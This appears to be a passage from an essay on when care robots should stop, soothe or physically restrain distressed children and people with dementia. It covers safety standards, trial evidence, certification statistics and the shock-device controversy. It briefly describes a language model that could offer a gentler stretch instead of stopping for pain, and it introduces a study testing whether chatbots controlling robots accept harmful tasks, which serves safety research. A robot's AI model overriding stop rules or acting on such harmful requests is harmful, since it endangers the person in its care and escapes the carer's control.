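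*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) adopts part of this position. It is a draft from Wybe Labs, a company that develops tools for governing autonomous machines. It proposes certifying care robots for one task at a time, and includes a profile of what a robot would have to demonstrate before it could help move someone between a bed and a wheelchair. The profile excludes people who are in active pain or cognitively unable to consent. The resident in the second case, who has dementia and perhaps a painful hip, might well be excluded on both grounds.

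The strict position would rule out too much if it covered every kind of foreseeable distress, because it would keep robots away from many of the people who stand to gain most from them. A child who is about to have a tube inserted will probably be frightened with or without a robot, and the robot in Groningen is there because of that fear. MammoBot is meant for people who may otherwise get no breast screening.

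A narrower version is more convincing. Staff should not use a robot if they expect the robot itself to cause distress, or if it cannot bring the person to safety once distressed. That would allow the dolphin story to continue until a particular child showed that the robot was making things worse. Before booking another robotic transfer, the home in the second case would also have to find out why the resident calls out, because "she does that most mornings" is evidence that the distress is foreseeable.

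### How a machine stops

Protective and emergency stops differ in what starts them and how the robot resumes, but an engineer also has to decide what happens to the motors' power. The international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts power to the motors immediately. Moving parts may coast or drop, unless brakes hold them.
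- **Category 1:** the motors stay powered while they bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on, so the motors can go on holding a position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, while a protective stop may also be category 2. The difference hardly matters for a small wheeled robot, but a robot carrying a resident could drop them in a category 0 stop if it has no brakes, and a category 2 stop holds them only while the power and controls work. A transfer robot therefore needs brakes that lock when the power fails and a way for the care worker to lower the resident by hand afterwards.

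ISO 13482 is the safety standard closest to these machines. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch and carry objects, physically assist people or transport them. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and the information users receive. According to a summary of the standard, these include emergency stop functions, limits on speed and force, and a distinction between contact the manufacturer allows and unintended contact. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a manufacturer that follows it gains a legal presumption that its robot meets the matching requirements of the relevant directive.

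A second edition is close to publication, and in June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on stopping, braking, power failure, mental stress, and the robot's autonomous decisions. But it excludes medical devices and toys, drops the clauses on robots that carry people, and sets no requirements for transporting them. Eide and Holt think a wheelchair-transfer robot would probably count as a medical device in the EU, and point instead to ISO 10535, the standard for patient hoists. The clause on mental stress may therefore not apply to robots that lift frightened people.

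Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that the people assigned to oversee them can bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. A robot therefore need not freeze if freezing would be unsafe. The article gives this control to the overseer, and does not require a button for the person the robot is holding or a robot that stops by itself when that person cries out. A care home could comply with a button on a nurse's tablet, which does little for the resident if the nurse is looking at something else.

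Not every assistive robot will be high-risk. The category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. One of those uses is inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain, so a robot that detects fear might fall under Annex III while one that detects only pain does not. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. Eide and Holt report that the Annex III obligations now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, designers of these robots can use Article 14 as guidance but are not required to follow it.

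### Getting the stop request through

A stop function works only if the user's request reaches it. Stefanakos and colleagues identified several ways a request to MammoBot could be missed or delayed: speech recognition might fail, the screen might miss a touch, or a busy processor might delay the command. They recommend separate channels for stop requests by voice, screen and manual control. At least one channel should meet safety standards and work independently of the screen's software. The robot should acknowledge each request with a sound or light, respond within a fixed time, and check that every motor has stopped.

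They also make restarting harder than stopping. After an interruption, the robot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned movement, and somebody must explicitly confirm that it may resume. The same should apply after a stop for distress, even if the crying has ended, because a resident may have gone quiet from exhaustion.

All three channels depend on somebody asking. The team's list of unsafe situations includes patients who do not report discomfort because they are afraid or have difficulty communicating. For these patients, the team's recommendations include regular checks on how they are feeling and a stop signal that takes little effort. These measures suit an adult who understands the procedure. A resident with advanced dementia may never understand that a button stops the arm that is hurting her, and a child who does not speak cannot use the voice channel.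 For them, the robot also needs triggers that do not depend on understanding, such as a cry or a push against the arm, and the carer needs a separate stop button.

Another approach is to let a language model decide whether to stop. In *StretchBot*, Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues (2026) built a robotic coach that leads people through stretching exercises. A language model receives a description of the objects in view, the progress of the exercise, what the user has said and, if that feature is on, a label for their apparent emotion. It then chooses whether to move to the next exercise, point at an object such as a water bottle, or end the routine. A hand-built network of facts also guides the choice, and includes a link from pain to stopping the exercise.

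That link is only a suggestion to the model, which may offer a gentler stretch instead. That flexibility is useful when a user mentions a stiff shoulder, but it makes the robot's response to a user in pain unpredictable, and none of the three commands calls a human. The model also runs only when the user says something. If the user stops in the middle of a stretch without speaking, a separate program that monitors posture resets its timer after 40 seconds and tells them how to correct their position, even though they could have frozen in pain.

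Slow replies are a further problem. In a pilot with three adults, who typed what they wanted to tell the robot, Vogelgesang and colleagues found that replies sometimes took between three and ten seconds. That delay is acceptable in a chat about stretching, but a transfer robot moving a resident at ten centimetres a second would carry them between 30 centimetres and a metre before it responded.

No participant reported an unsafe suggestion, but the study involved three adults stretching in a laboratory, so it could not show how the system handles distress. Vogelgesang and colleagues recommend that fixed rules, separate from the conversation, govern emergency interruptions, and that assistive robots should not rely on emotion signals alone. A language model might still be useful as an additional trigger, since it could recognise that "I don't like this any more" means stop. But it should not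 be able to cancel or delay a stop that a simpler rule has started.

### Stopping halfway through a lift

The main objection to a default stop is that stopping can injure people. If the robot in the second case freezes halfway, the resident may twist or grab at something while she hangs there. If it treats her push as a refusal and lets go, she falls. In the earlier calculation, a needless stop may now do more harm than carrying on for a few more seconds.

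This is a good objection to freezing and to letting go, but a much weaker one to stopping and handing over, because the robot can stop its task while still supporting the person. European machinery law already makes this distinction. It requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. The exception in section 33 for treatments that are dangerous to discontinue follows the same reasoning.

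The mammography analysis shows why a robot needs separate rules for ending movement and ending support. Stefanakos and colleagues gave a high hazard rating to releasing a patient who is still leaning on the robot's arms, but rated holding her longer than necessary as only an annoyance. Stopping movement too early is less harmful than stopping it too late, but the reverse is true of support.

The MammoBot team's requirements show how easily softening in response to distress can conflict with keeping the user supported. The team wants the robot to become less rigid when it detects discomfort, and to move into a low-force, low-rigidity posture after an interruption. This may relieve someone sitting securely in a wheelchair, but it could remove the support that someone else needs to stay upright. That is presumably why the team also recommends defining safe limits for how loose the arms may become.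 If a robot that bears a resident's whole weight softened whenever she was distressed, it could drop her.

The stop rule for a transfer therefore has to name a safe state for each phase. A care home and manufacturer might begin with something like this:

| Phase of the transfer | Safe state if the resident cries out or pushes | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| On the bed, before the lift | Stop and slowly withdraw the arms | Lifting to see whether the resident settles |
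| Just above the bed | Lower the resident back onto it | Freezing in the air |
| Between bed and chair | Stop travelling but keep supporting, then lower at the nearer place unless the care worker chooses otherwise | Letting go, or gripping harder to finish |
| Just above the chair | Finish lowering | Travelling all the way back to the bed |
| In the chair, still attached | Stop, with the chair's brakes on, until the care worker frees the resident | Pulling away or driving off |

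The middle phase is the hardest. The robot should pause for only a few seconds, because hanging in the air may be what frightens the resident. "Nearer" should mean quicker to reach safely, so if returning to the bed takes four seconds and reaching the chair takes nine, the default is the bed, provided nobody has moved it. This default applies only until the care worker decides what to do, and she needs to be able to override it. If she suspects a hip injury, for example, she may prefer the bed even when the chair is closer, because sitting bends the hip.

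Eide and Holt's draft profile sets numerical thresholds for part of this problem. A robot would have to pause within 500 milliseconds of a verbal or non-verbal sign of distress. If the resident tilted more than eight degrees from the planned path, the robot would have to begin actively supporting them within 150 milliseconds. It would also have to interrupt the movement if unexpected force exceeded 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Eide and Holt did not test a robot and do not claim to have validated these thresholds.

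The two time limits could easily apply together, since a frightened person often cries out and jerks sideways at once. The robot would begin its supporting movement within 150 milliseconds, and a pause that halted every motor up to 350 milliseconds later could cut that movement short. To meet both requirements, the pause must stop the journey towards the chair but leave the support running, and the response to imbalance must take priority.

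Two other provisions need similar care. The robot must obtain a consent signal at each change of phase, and must halt and ask for human review if the signal is missing or unclear. If the phase changes while the resident is in mid-air, a resident too frightened to answer will be left hanging. The home should place the consent points where the bed or chair carries the resident's weight. The profile also forbids the robot to complete a transfer once it detects instability. Taken literally, this would stop it from lowering a swaying resident the last few centimetres into the chair. A better rule would forbid the robot to continue as planned and require it to set the resident down at the nearest safe place.

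### What thirty trials can show

To pass the distress part of the profile, a robot would have to detect at least 95 per cent of standardised signals in 30 or more staged scenarios. With exactly 30, it could miss one and still pass, because 29 out of 30 is 96.7 per cent.

A robot can get a perfect score on such a small test by luck. One that misses 10 per cent of signals still has about a 4 per cent chance of detecting all 30 (0.9 to the power of 30). Statisticians usually reject an assumption if it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance, so a perfect score rules out miss rates above roughly 10 per cent, but not rates much lower than that. Eide and Holt get the same figure from the "rule of three", a shortcut that divides three by the number of trials. They do not give the limit for a robot that misses one signal and still passes, but an exact calculation puts it at about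 15 per cent.

A poor robot could also pass quite often. One that misses 10 per cent of signals has about an 18 per cent chance of missing no more than one in 30, and so of passing at the first attempt. In a home where one transfer a day involves real distress, that robot would miss about three cases a month.

Showing 95 per cent detection at the usual level of confidence would take 59 scenarios without a miss, or 93 with one miss. The gap between the requirement and the test is wider for imbalance. Eide and Holt allow no undetected critical events, but their minimum test uses 15 simulated events, and they estimate that a system that detects all 15 could still miss about 19 per cent of such events.

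They accept that a test this small cannot settle the matter, and they require monitoring for missed distress once the robot is in use. They also require a qualified care worker to be present throughout every transfer, ready to intervene. That worker may hear a cry the robot missed, and needs a stop control that works whether or not the robot has detected anything.

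## The case for staying and soothing

Stopping and handing over works only if someone is available to take over. In the first case, the only staff member is next door with another child, and at night in a care home the nearest care worker may be two floors away. Until someone arrives, the person in distress has only the robot for company. A robot that stays could use those minutes to calm them.

There are two further arguments for staying. First, sudden withdrawal may add to the distress. A child who has been chatting to a robot for twenty minutes, and sees its screen go blank as soon as they cry, could easily think they had broken it or driven it away. Second, calming someone early may spare them from restraint. If a familiar song keeps a tearful child from becoming violent, staff won't need to hold the child when they arrive. The American and English rules already tell staff to prefer gentler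 measures where these are likely to work.

A robot can stop its task, move out of the way, call a carer and still stay near the person. The disagreement is over whether it should then talk, sing or offer a hug, or stay quiet until someone comes. The answer depends mainly on how well robots soothe people and how often they make things worse.

### Robotic pets in dementia care

Most of the trial evidence on adults concerns Paro, a robotic seal that senses touch, sight, sound and posture, and moves in response. In *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2021) searched for randomised trials published up to February 2019 and pooled the three with usable figures on agitation, all of which used Paro. Across their 214 participants, agitation fell more in the robot groups (standardised mean difference −0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.64 to −0.10).

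People with Paro improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than people without it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the robot group would show a better change than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the robot had no effect. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 53 to 67 per cent. This is a modest average benefit, and a care home could not count on it for any particular resident.

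Two of the three trials were small, with 51 people in Norway and 24 in New Zealand, and neither showed a clear effect alone. The result therefore depends largely on an Australian trial by Moyle and colleagues (2017), which provided 139 of the 214 people. The full Australian trial was much larger, with 138 residents assigned to Paro, 140 to a plush toy and 137 to usual care. It ran 15-minute sessions on three afternoons a week for ten weeks.

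Moyle and colleagues' results are less favourable to the robot than the pooled figure suggests. In video recordings, residents with Paro were less agitated than those who had usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Lu and colleagues nevertheless list this result as an improvement. Paro did better than the plush toy only at engaging residents, so some of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold. Koh, Ang and Casey (2021), in *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, cite a cost-effectiveness analysis in which a plush toy was marginally better value for money than the robot.

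In all three pooled trials, trained staff ran sessions at least twice a week as a planned activity. The trials can show whether regular contact with Paro makes residents calmer over several weeks, but not what happens when a robot starts to sing to someone who is already screaming, which is the situation a stop rule has to cover.

A trial of a talking robot has the same gap. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gave some care-home residents in England and Japan up to 18 hours with Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot, over two weeks. Among the 33 residents who finished, those with a robot improved more in emotional wellbeing than those with usual care. Loneliness did not change significantly. The team tested many outcomes and comparisons, so one or two favourable results could be due to chance. They also recruited only residents who were unlikely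 to become aggressive and had enough cognitive ability to take part, which left out many of the people whose distress would be hardest to handle.

### Residents whom robots upset

The Dutch interviews about SARA are more relevant here because staff described using the robot with residents who were already agitated. Staff in both organisations told Zuurbier and Smaling about calming effects, but only staff in the dementia organisation said the robot had made anyone's distress worse. One suggestion was to keep the volume consistent across videos, because loud noise overstimulated residents.

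The interviews do not show that SARA is safe for people with intellectual disabilities. Only three of the seven interviewees worked with this group, and one of the three described a resident who refused to respond to the robot at all. The resident said that staff should come themselves if they wanted to talk or wanted the resident to exercise.

Koh and colleagues reviewed nine studies of robotic cats and dogs that cost little more than 100 dollars each. Most of the studies were of poor to fair quality. Five reported less agitation in people with dementia, but only one, a nursing-home study with 11 residents, measured it with a scale. In that study, agitation scores improved but the use of psychotropic drugs stayed the same. In the most dramatic report, a single patient with terminal restlessness showed almost no physical aggression within 24 hours of meeting a robotic cat.

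The same review contains the clearest accounts of robotic pets frightening people. One person with dementia became anxious about the cat's wellbeing when it meowed, and in such cases relatives switched it off. The sounds also disturbed a person with active psychosis. Some people thought the cat was falling when it rolled over. A nursing-home resident asked for a cage and collar, and grew frustrated because he believed he had to look after the animal. Others found the pets "creepy", and a few people tried to harm them.

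In most of these incidents the robot was working as its makers intended, so a check for faults would find nothing wrong. The same meow can comfort one resident and alarm another. Staff therefore need to introduce the robot on a calm day, with a familiar carer present, to learn how a person responds to it before relying on it in a crisis. In one of the nursing-home studies, staff put the robot cat in the resident's arms, talked about it and then left the resident alone with it, so nobody would have been there to turn it off if the resident had decided it was ill.

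### Robots beside frightened children

The evidence for soothing is stronger for children having injections or blood tests, because researchers have tested robots at the moment the child is afraid. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (Foster, Stinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of ten randomised trials with 815 children. Robots significantly reduced anxiety and distressed attempts to avoid the needle, but their effects on pain and fear were not statistically significant.

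Foster and colleagues' robot, a small humanoid called NAO, chooses among its activities itself while a nurse inserts an intravenous line, whereas most earlier robots followed a script or an operator. The team tried it with 25 children in two Canadian emergency departments. Some parents said it took the pressure off them to distract the child, and staff welcomed it. Some children found it creepy, and in the first round of tests it occasionally failed to stop when asked. This usability study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the robot reduced distress. They have since begun a randomised trial.

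A larger study, *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* (Neerincx, Plat and De Graaf, 2025), compared two ways of soothing children in the queue at a Dutch vaccination event. For 40 seconds, a robot either led a breathing exercise or gave some encouragement and opened its arms for a hug. In questionnaires from 225 children aged 8 to 12, fear and anxiety changed by similar amounts with both.

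Whether the child joined in seemed to matter more. On a five-point scale, average anxiety fell from 2.99 to 2.37 among children who did the exercise or hugged the robot, but only from 2.92 to 2.85 among those who just watched. Most of the fall was among girls. The results for fear were similar, but the published figures are inconsistent because the averages for girls and boys (2.60 and 2.08) are lower than every average for the children who joined in or watched.

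Even the anxiety result is weak evidence that the robot calmed anyone. Every child met the robot, so there was no comparison group, and the children answered the second questionnaire after the injection, when many would have felt relieved anyway. They also chose whether to take part, and those who felt able to hug an unfamiliar robot may have been about to calm down regardless. A third of the children did not report what they had done.

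*Evaluating the Role of a Socially Assistive Robot in Children's Mental Health* (Kitt, Crossman and colleagues, 2021) did have a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned children aged 7 to 10 to go through a standard stress test with or without Paro in the room, and analysed results from 70 of them. The robot did not reduce stress. Children with Paro seemed to lose more of their positive feelings, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the groups' starting levels.

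The researchers excluded another eight children, mostly because the child asked to skip part of the test or the experimenters cut it short when they saw the child's stress rise. This was good practice, but the study therefore provides the least evidence about the children who were most upset. In an earlier experiment by the same group, playing with a social robot after a stressful task raised children's positive feelings but did not change their negative feelings, anxiety or levels of the stress hormone cortisol. A robot may therefore make a child smile without making them less anxious, so staff should not take a smile as proof that the distress is over.

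These results may differ because a robot's presence does little by itself, while giving the child something absorbing to do can help. Paro was just in the room while the children in the stress test had to concentrate on something else, whereas the robots in the needle trials danced, talked or coached. If so, soothing will work best when distress is mild, because an overwhelmed child may be unable to follow a breathing exercise.

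### Does leaving make things worse?

Researchers have taken the risk of withdrawal seriously. Papadopoulos and colleagues set aside extra time after the last session in case residents were sad to lose Pepper. The emergency staff who helped design the Canadian robot wanted it to stay after the needle, to praise the child and talk about what had happened. Koh and colleagues describe residents who became so attached to a robotic pet that they were reluctant to share it, and researchers who worried about what would happen if a robot broke down. None of these studies compared a robot that stopped abruptly during distress with one that stayed.

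The argument is still plausible, and a designer can respond to it with simple changes. Before going quiet, the robot can tell the user that it is stopping and which carer is coming, and it can leave its face on the screen.

Attachment is also a reason not to rely on the robot too much. The more a resident depends on it for comfort, the harder it will be for them when the robot is charging, under repair or in someone else's room. One of the Dutch interviewees feared that residents with intellectual disabilities could become so attached to SARA that they would respond less to staff. A care home that uses a robot to soothe people should keep up the other things that comfort them.

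### Fewer restraints in homes with robots

If robots calm people early, nursing homes with robots should use fewer restraints. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) appears to support this. In survey data collected over time from Japanese nursing homes, those that adopted robots also reported less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers.

But the study covered transfer robots, mobility robots that help residents move around or bathe, and monitoring and communication devices such as bed sensors, and soothing was not their main job. If staff know when a resident is getting up, they may feel able to do without bed rails. That would reduce restraint without calming anybody, although monitoring can also keep people still, as CMS's warning about audible alarms shows.

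The robots may not have caused the reduction. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also found that homes with robots employed more staff and kept them longer, and a home with more experienced staff has less reason to restrain people. A new manager might buy robots and introduce a policy against restraint in the same year. Following the same homes over time helps rule out differences that never change, such as the building, but not changes that happen at the same time.

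The idea that a soothing robot prevents restraint is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has little evidence behind it so far. To test it directly, researchers would need to give soothing robots to some randomly chosen units and count restraints in all of them. Lu and colleagues' review covered agitation, depression and quality of life, but not restraint. Its nearest evidence concerns drugs, some uses of which count as restraint under American rules. Two of the Paro trials in its table, from Norway and the United States, reported lower use of medication, but both are rated there as low quality.

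### Distraction during unwanted care

The better a robot soothes, the more easily staff can use it to get past a refusal. Staff at the Dutch dementia organisation played music and videos on SARA during personal care to reduce resistance. One resident often complained during her morning routine, so they made her a programme of her favourite songs. She sang along while they finished the whole routine, and a staff member described her as "genuinely engaged".

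This may have been kind. But the resident might have been complaining because the water was cold, her shoulder hurt or she did not want this person to wash her. The songs could have ended the complaints without anyone learning the cause. The Canadian team's plans have a similar tension, since one of the robot's goals around the needle was to keep the patient still.

Defenders of distraction can reply that playing a song doesn't force the resident to do anything. If she has to be washed and resists, the alternative may be two care workers holding her arms, which CMS treats as restraint. Music may also change how she experiences the wash. A person who listens to the radio at the dentist has not been tricked into treatment. For someone who forgets every explanation within a minute, making the experience pleasant may be more respectful than explaining it again.

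This is a good reply when the music makes the care more bearable for the resident, but not when it only hides her refusal. Staff can try to tell the difference by pausing the wash while the music continues. If she stiffens or pushes each time they start again, the music has probably been hiding her objection to the wash. Pausing the music instead would be a poorer test, because she might just be annoyed at losing the song.

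The carer should decide whether to use distraction, after first looking for pain and other causes. A resident who pushes someone away during a song may still be refusing, and the robot must not respond by turning up the volume. Soothing need not discourage refusal. In the Dutch vaccination study, for example, the robot told children before offering a hug that they could choose which arm to use and should speak up if they were uncomfortable.

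### Limits on a soothing attempt

The studies support having the robot briefly try to soothe the user while another person is close by. Parents stood beside their children in the vaccination queue, nurses worked next to the emergency robot, and researchers watched Pepper's sessions by video from nearby. Almost none of this evidence concerns a robot alone with someone in serious distress.

A carer should therefore be present, or the robot should call one before it begins to soothe. Suppose the robot tries soothing for two minutes and a carer takes three minutes to arrive. The person waits five minutes for help if the robot calls only after soothing fails, instead of three if it calls at once. When the carer arrives, the robot should stop talking. The Canadian emergency staff insisted that the robot never speak over them, and that they be able to pause it immediately if a child's condition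 worsened.

The attempt also needs a time limit, although none of these studies establishes what it should be. The vaccination robot's soothing script took 40 seconds, and the Canadian team allowed their robot two to eight minutes during the needle insertion. Both timings suit a planned procedure better than a sudden crisis. A care home might start with one minute per approach and two minutes in total, then adjust these limits for individual residents. After that, the robot should stop trying to soothe the resident but stay quietly nearby until the carer comes, unless its presence seems to be the problem.

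Within that time, the robot should change its approach only once. Each failure makes it less likely that this robot can help this person, and each new attempt adds noise and movement. Suppose the robot can soothe half of residents, and each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of working on any one of them. The first attempt then has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails, the third has about 8 per cent. These starting figures are invented, but the chance falls in the same way whenever there are some people the robot cannot soothe at all.

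Changes in the robot's behaviour should usually reduce stimulation. Foster and colleagues' robot checks whether the child is highly anxious, tries a distraction such as a dance, then a calming activity such as a breathing exercise, and checks again. For a resident with dementia who is already overwhelmed, it would be safer to start with soft music and then try silence.

If distress rises at any point, the robot should stop soothing without waiting for the time cap. The Canadian robot stops when a child is both highly anxious and disengaged from it, because more noise and an unwanted voice could make things worse. That condition is too narrow for general use. Someone who believes a robotic cat is ill, for example, is paying close attention to it while becoming more frightened by it. Rising distress should be enough to stop the robot, even if the person is still engaged with it. Detecting the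 rise is a separate problem, and in Canada an operator with a tablet made the final judgment of how anxious the child was.

Staff also have to understand why the robot stops. Some of the Canadian operators were surprised when it ended a session, so they began avoiding the tablet choices that led to a stop. The technical team noticed this only because expected sequences were missing from the robot's records. The team rewrote the questions on the tablet and explained the robot's behaviour more clearly, and later records showed that the operators had changed what they did. A care home could easily have the same problem if its staff see a stop as a malfunction.

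For the nine-year-old in the first case, these limits leave the robot a small role. Once it has cleared the doorway and called the staff member, it can say who is coming and offer one thing known to comfort this child, such as a particular story. The robot should go quiet if the crying gets louder, and it should not follow with the story still playing if the child walks away.

The transfer robot in the second case has even less reason to soothe. Playing a song while the resident hangs in the air would distract her from a movement she may be refusing, and it must never delay lowering her to the bed or chair. The care worker is already beside her and can comfort her without the robot's help once she is safely down.

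## Whether a robot may hold, block or confine a person

Sometimes there is no time to call a carer or soothe the person. For example, a four-year-old might slip out of a hospital playroom and run towards a busy road, or a care-home resident with dementia might hurry towards an open stairwell, with only a robot close enough to reach them. If the robot sends an alert, says something kind and keeps out of the way, it will have followed all the advice so far, but the child may still die.

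### The case for physical protection

Holding a four-year-old for ten seconds unnecessarily may frighten or bruise her, which is far less serious than letting a car kill her. She has not knowingly accepted the risk from the car, because at her age she barely understands it. A passer-by who could have caught her sleeve and did nothing would struggle to excuse himself. The designers of a robot that stands still have even less excuse, since they had months to decide what it should do.

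People already accept machines that physically prevent injury. Lift doors stay shut between floors, and many cars brake for a pedestrian even if the driver doesn't.

Physical protection might even give people more freedom. A unit without reliable staff to stop a child at the road may lock the garden door all day. If a robot at the gate could stop the one child who runs, the others could go outside, and a few seconds of force against one child would replace hours of confinement for all of them.

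These arguments are strongest when the danger is deadly and immediate, the person cannot understand it, and nobody else can act. They do not justify holding a resident who is only crying, or stopping an adult who understands a risk and chooses to take it.

### Where protection becomes control

Noel and Amanda Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, conceded that it would be hard to object if a robot stopped a child from running into heavy traffic, but they saw a slippery slope from there towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that can predict danger could warn a child, take matches from her hands, stand between her and a fire, or restrain her from a "dangerous or naughty action". Restraining her for being naughty enforces obedience rather than safety. In the Sharkeys' extreme example, a robot takes a child's doughnuts away to prevent obesity. They also doubted that a robot's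 sensors could establish which activities are dangerous.

*Granny and the robots* (2012) applies the same argument to older people. A robot might turn off a forgotten cooker, or gently restrain someone from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. It might also guide a person back indoors whenever she went out, which the paper warns could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". The chair is a harder case than the road, because an adult may know that she could fall and still want what is in the cupboard. Even people who put autonomy first may make an exception for safety, and that exception could be used to justify almost any restriction on a frail person.

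A robot would also have to know a lot about the person. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives the example of an older person who opens a drawer full of sharp knives. A carer who sprang on her would normally be in the wrong. If she had severe suicidal tendencies, however, the carer might have a duty to restrain her. If she had dementia but was well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate. With a young child, the carer should take the knives away. A robot's camera would record much the same scene for all three adults, so the robot could not choose the right response without knowing the person's history.

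Early replies to the Sharkeys dealt more with attachment than with restraint. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with many of their points but thought they exaggerated the psychological threat. One could make a similar complaint about the doughnut example, since it doesn't justify letting a child run under a lorry. In their response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), the Sharkeys placed themselves in the middle ground among their commentators.

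*Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses the tensions that can arise between older people and their carers when a robot monitors the older person at home. These tensions suggest that a robot could end up controlling a person because a carer wants it to, which is a more ordinary possibility than the robot overstepping by itself. For example, a worried daughter may want the robot to keep her father in his chair when he wants to get up.

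A slippery-slope argument needs a reason why one step would lead to the next, and staffing is one. Sharkey warned in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* that because robot minders keep children physically safe, adults could leave children without human contact for many hours or even days. If a robot could hold a child back from the road, a manager might feel able to leave one adult on duty instead of two. Emergencies with no adult nearby would then become more common.

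### Electric shocks as a precedent

A second reason comes from the electric shock devices used at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, which serves children and adults with developmental disabilities or behavioural problems. *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices for Children With Autism*, published in the newsletter tdefender, describes how they work. The person carries the device in a backpack, with wires running to electrodes on their arms and legs. When a staff member sees a "targeted behaviour", such as aggression, they press a button on a remote control and the device delivers a two-second shock. The newsletter, which opposes the practice, cites figures from the news site STAT showing that 54 of the centre's 347 residents receive shocks.

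The Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System, developed in the 1980s, delivered shocks without a person triggering them. When a sensor on the head detected that someone had struck themselves, the device shocked their arm or leg.

Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reports that officials at the centre say they use shocks on people who have exhausted other treatments. Critics describe much wider use. Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026) quotes an autistic commenter who said that people received shocks for not taking off a coat and for screaming in pain from an earlier shock. People can also be shocked for trying to remove the electrodes.

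The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says there is no evidence that the shocks calm people, and lists burns and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks. It proposed a ban in 2016 and issued one in 2020. This was its third ban of a medical device, according to RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA’s ban of electric shock*. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021, holding that the FDA could not prohibit a device for one use while leaving it legal for others. The full court refused to rehear the case, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021).

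Congress then gave the FDA the power it had lacked, and in March 2024 the agency proposed a new ban. It missed its deadline to decide by the end of May 2026 (*As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, a STAT report reposted by JBizNews). At the start of June the agency still had not issued a final rule, and the centre could keep using the devices.

These shocks cause pain after the behaviour, to change what the person does next time, whereas a robot that blocks the way to a road would prevent one injury and then move aside. The shock devices are therefore not evidence that all physical protection is wrong. But they do support the Sharkeys' worry about where permission would end. If the critics' accounts are right, a measure that the centre describes as a last resort came to be used for trivial behaviour, even though a person had to press the button each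 time.

The shock for screaming also illustrates a risk in designing a robot's grip. If a program treats struggling as a sign of continuing danger, the robot will hold on longer to a person who struggles because they are frightened of being held.

### What "intervening" involves

A robot could intervene by warning someone, standing in their way, closing a door, holding them, or taking away their walking aid. These acts require different judgements and cause different injuries.

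**Warning** is the least demanding option for the robot. It has to detect that the person is approaching a hazard and choose words they can understand. A sudden voice can still cause harm if it startles someone at the top of the stairs and they turn round and lose their balance.

**Standing in the way** requires the robot to predict the person's path and whether they can stop. A child running at three metres a second covers the last six metres to a road in two seconds, while a robot moving at one metre a second covers only two metres. To intercept her, the robot must already be at the gate or be much faster, but a fast, heavy robot could injure her and a light one might not stop her. An older resident could fall by walking into the robot or swerving around it.

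**Closing a door** can be dangerous, though it looks gentler because the robot need not touch anyone. The door may crush a child's fingers, or shut a resident in with a fire or an attacker. The program must therefore establish who is on each side and why the person wants to leave. If the robot gets this wrong and then loses its network connection, there may be nobody to open the door again.

**Holding** is the most demanding. The robot must choose where to grip and how hard, check that the person can breathe, and recognise when the danger has passed. Older people's skin tears easily and their bones can break. Pressure on the chest or neck during a struggle can stop a person from breathing, and people have died this way while trained staff held them. The robot would also need a safe response to a power failure, because a grip that locks could trap the person and one that opens could drop them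 into the danger.

**Taking away a walking aid** can look like tidying up. To do it safely, the robot would have to know whose frame it is, whether that person agrees to its removal, and whether they will try to stand without it. A resident who gets up at night without the frame may fall on the way to the toilet, and in a fire she may be unable to leave.

### Language models and the walking frame

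Some robots use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to turn spoken requests into actions. A busy care worker could ask such a robot to put a resident's walking frame in the corner so that the resident stays in her chair. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbots respond to requests like this.

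The researchers used four chatbots available in December 2023: ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and HuggingChat running Meta's Llama 2. Their prompt said that a language model was controlling a robot with arms, would receive accurate descriptions of what its cameras saw, and could talk to people. Each chatbot then had to fill in a table about a list of tasks, which included 31 harmful ones and ordinary jobs such as making coffee.

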